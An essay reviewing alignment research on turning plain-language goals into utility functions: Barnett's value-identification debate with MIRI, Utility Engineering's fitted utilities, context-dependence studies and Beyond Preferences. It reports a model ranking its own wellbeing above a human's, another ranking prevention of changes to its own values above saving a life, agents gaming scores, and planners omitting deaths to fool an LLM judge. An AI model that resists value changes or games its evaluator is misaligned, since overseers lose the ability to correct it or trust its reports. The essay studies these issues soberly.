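Someone who wants a disease cured could ask for that in words instead of providing comparisons. In *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, mlogan calls this circular. Language models now act on sentences every day, but nobody has written down how to turn a sentence into a utility function.

If you ask a current chatbot to cure Alzheimer's disease, it will typically tell you that no cure exists and offer to explain the treatments or help plan research. If you then ask it to plan a drug trial, the plan will normally include consent forms and safety monitoring, even if you mentioned neither. It will not suggest killing the patients, though that would also leave nobody with the disease.

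Researchers once expected much more trouble with such requests. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda that describes a hypothetical superintelligent system built to cure cancer. The system steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people to use as test subjects. About a year after the essay, Barnett added that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. He thinks it is misguided to describe these models as machines that follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, as people once feared.

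Developers produced this behaviour with examples and feedback, without defining the motive to obey. The circularity objection therefore applies to using plain language to write a utility function, but not to using it to get help.

The chatbot's good behaviour is also limited evidence of how a machine would behave if it could carry out the cure itself. A chatbot writes a plan, and doctors, regulators and patients decide what to do with it. Agents that act for themselves and receive a score for the result have behaved worse, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Stating a goal in plain language also doesn't settle people's disagreements, such as the one about who has Alzheimer's disease, so the machine has to ask or choose.

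### Knowing what people value

Barnett's essay started a long argument about whether language models should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett agreed that these researchers had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people. But they had also described a second problem, value identification, which meant specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones well enough for a machine to maximise it safely. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was close to solving this as well as an average human could. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4, it will usually judge reasonably whether that outcome is good.

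Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding human values, because a machine that understood them might still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 states its judgements openly, so a designer could use it as a function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about those values, or that having such a function would make another machine care about them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what a machine prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of that detail has to get into those preferences, and designers have no reliable way to put even one simple thing there. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become as good at language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

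Another participant described Barnett's idea as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would align a superintelligence. Others objected that a stranger would be slower than the machine and know little about the decision, while a language model built into the machine could draw on everything the machine knew.

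That answers the practical complaints about the telephone, but it doesn't ensure that the judge receives an accurate description. Suppose a planning machine writes a summary of each plan's outcome and has a language model score it. For the plan in which ten patients die, "nobody in the town has the disease any more" is true and would probably score well. The judge needs to be told about the deaths, but a machine searching for high scores will favour summaries that omit them. To get an accurate description, the designer would need something like ARC's direct translator, which reports what the machine's model represents rather than what a person would believe. Barnett is right that machines can now supply judgements that nobody could write out as a formula, at least for outcomes that someone has described honestly and in full.

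Some participants questioned the distinction between predicting preferences and having them. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people want. Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers start a reward model from a trained language model, so the reward model should already have whatever the language model knows about people. But having that knowledge doesn't guarantee that the reward model's score depends on the right part of it, as the GPT-4o update showed.

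Vojta Kovarik put the dispute in a more testable form. He thinks current language models care about our preferences, and that the question is whether powerful ones would do so robustly. They would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations and keep to them under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules) without separate filters. The experiments on over-optimisation bear on the condition about stronger optimisation, and so far they show that learned scores become less reliable as optimisation increases.

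### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Barnett proposed using a language model to judge outcomes for another machine. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked whether language models have utilities of their own. They warned against confusing these utilities with a reward model's scores, which guide training but need not match what the trained model prefers.

Researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and tested 23 language models. For each pair of descriptions, the model had to answer only "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state of the world it would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and repeated each question to estimate how often the model chose each outcome.

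To turn these choices into utilities, they assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the underlying idea in 1927, and *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method to study models' views on teaching, lists Bradley and Terry's formula as a related approach.

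Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more consistently. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also gave a gamble a utility closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

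Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated the exchange rates by fitting a curve U(N) = a × ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. Modest changes in the fitted utilities can therefore change the rate a great deal. With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of 10, and half that difference gives a rate of about 3.

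The utilities inferred from a model's answers can change with the wording of the questions. One reader reran part of the experiment and noted that "600 people are saved" does not specify what happens to the people in the other option. When the question stated who would die in each case, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the original question deliberately asked about the world that each piece of news implied, so the new wording described different worlds. On that reading, the utilities measure how welcome a piece of news is, as in Jeffrey's theory, and "the value of an American life" is a misleading name for the result. He also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

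### When the context changes

Real requests come as part of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes, both with no surrounding task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 means identical order. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, and receiving money ranked above debt, almost regardless of context.

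Finer comparisons were less stable. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with "no change" set at zero, also varied across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs varied far more, but a ratio can change greatly when its denominator is close to zero, so the median is the better guide. In the school essay context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for none of them in the news, Reddit and neutral contexts.

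In a related experiment where a model compared countries, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such shifts might be just noise from different wording. Changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10%. *Framing Matters* (2026) found that telling a story in value-laden language changed models' choices about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, while making the story more vivid had almost no effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

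Stable answers don't always come from stable values either, since a model can also produce them by multiplying the numbers in the question. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that larger models choose between gambles more consistently, and suggests that this is because they more often calculate the expected value when the question makes that easy. The answers became unstable again in three test cases where the outcomes were plain quantities, such as fewer trips or less revenue, with no stated consequences.

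The fitted utilities may also have little effect on what models do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94% of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome the model had been offered compared the results:

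| What differed between the two requests | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing, although other changes to the request clearly did. In three of the four sets of outcomes, however, both the high- and the low-ranked options saved lives and differed mainly in whose lives they saved. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality, so the models did not ignore what their work would pay for. *Value Leakage* (2026) also found that models' persistence at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. A utility function fitted to answers is therefore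 an unreliable guide to behaviour, but models' apparent preferences can sometimes affect their work.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Reward models and fitted utilities start from choices between options. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this is the wrong starting point. On their account, people construct preferences from values, reasons and social norms, and a ranking of options discards most of that content. Two patients may both refuse an operation, one because she fears the pain and the other because her religion forbids it. A comparison records the same choice for both, but only the first patient would accept a painless operation.

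They also deny that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options on one scale. Someone may be unable to say whether two more years of life are better or worse than keeping their memory, without being indifferent between them. One test for indifference is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent person would choose the extra life if it were a day longer, but many people would still be unable to decide. Bradley and Terry's formula has to give each option a number even when a person cannot rank them.

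Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by the people they affect, rather than to satisfy preferences. A medical assistant, like a doctor, would have duties to inform patients and respect their refusals, even if a sum of preferences favoured doing otherwise. This fits the case of curing a disease better than any single score, because people can agree that an operation needs consent while disagreeing about how much health is worth. They would still have to negotiate what counts as consent, and the machine would have to distinguish a patient who agreed from one whose signature was forged.
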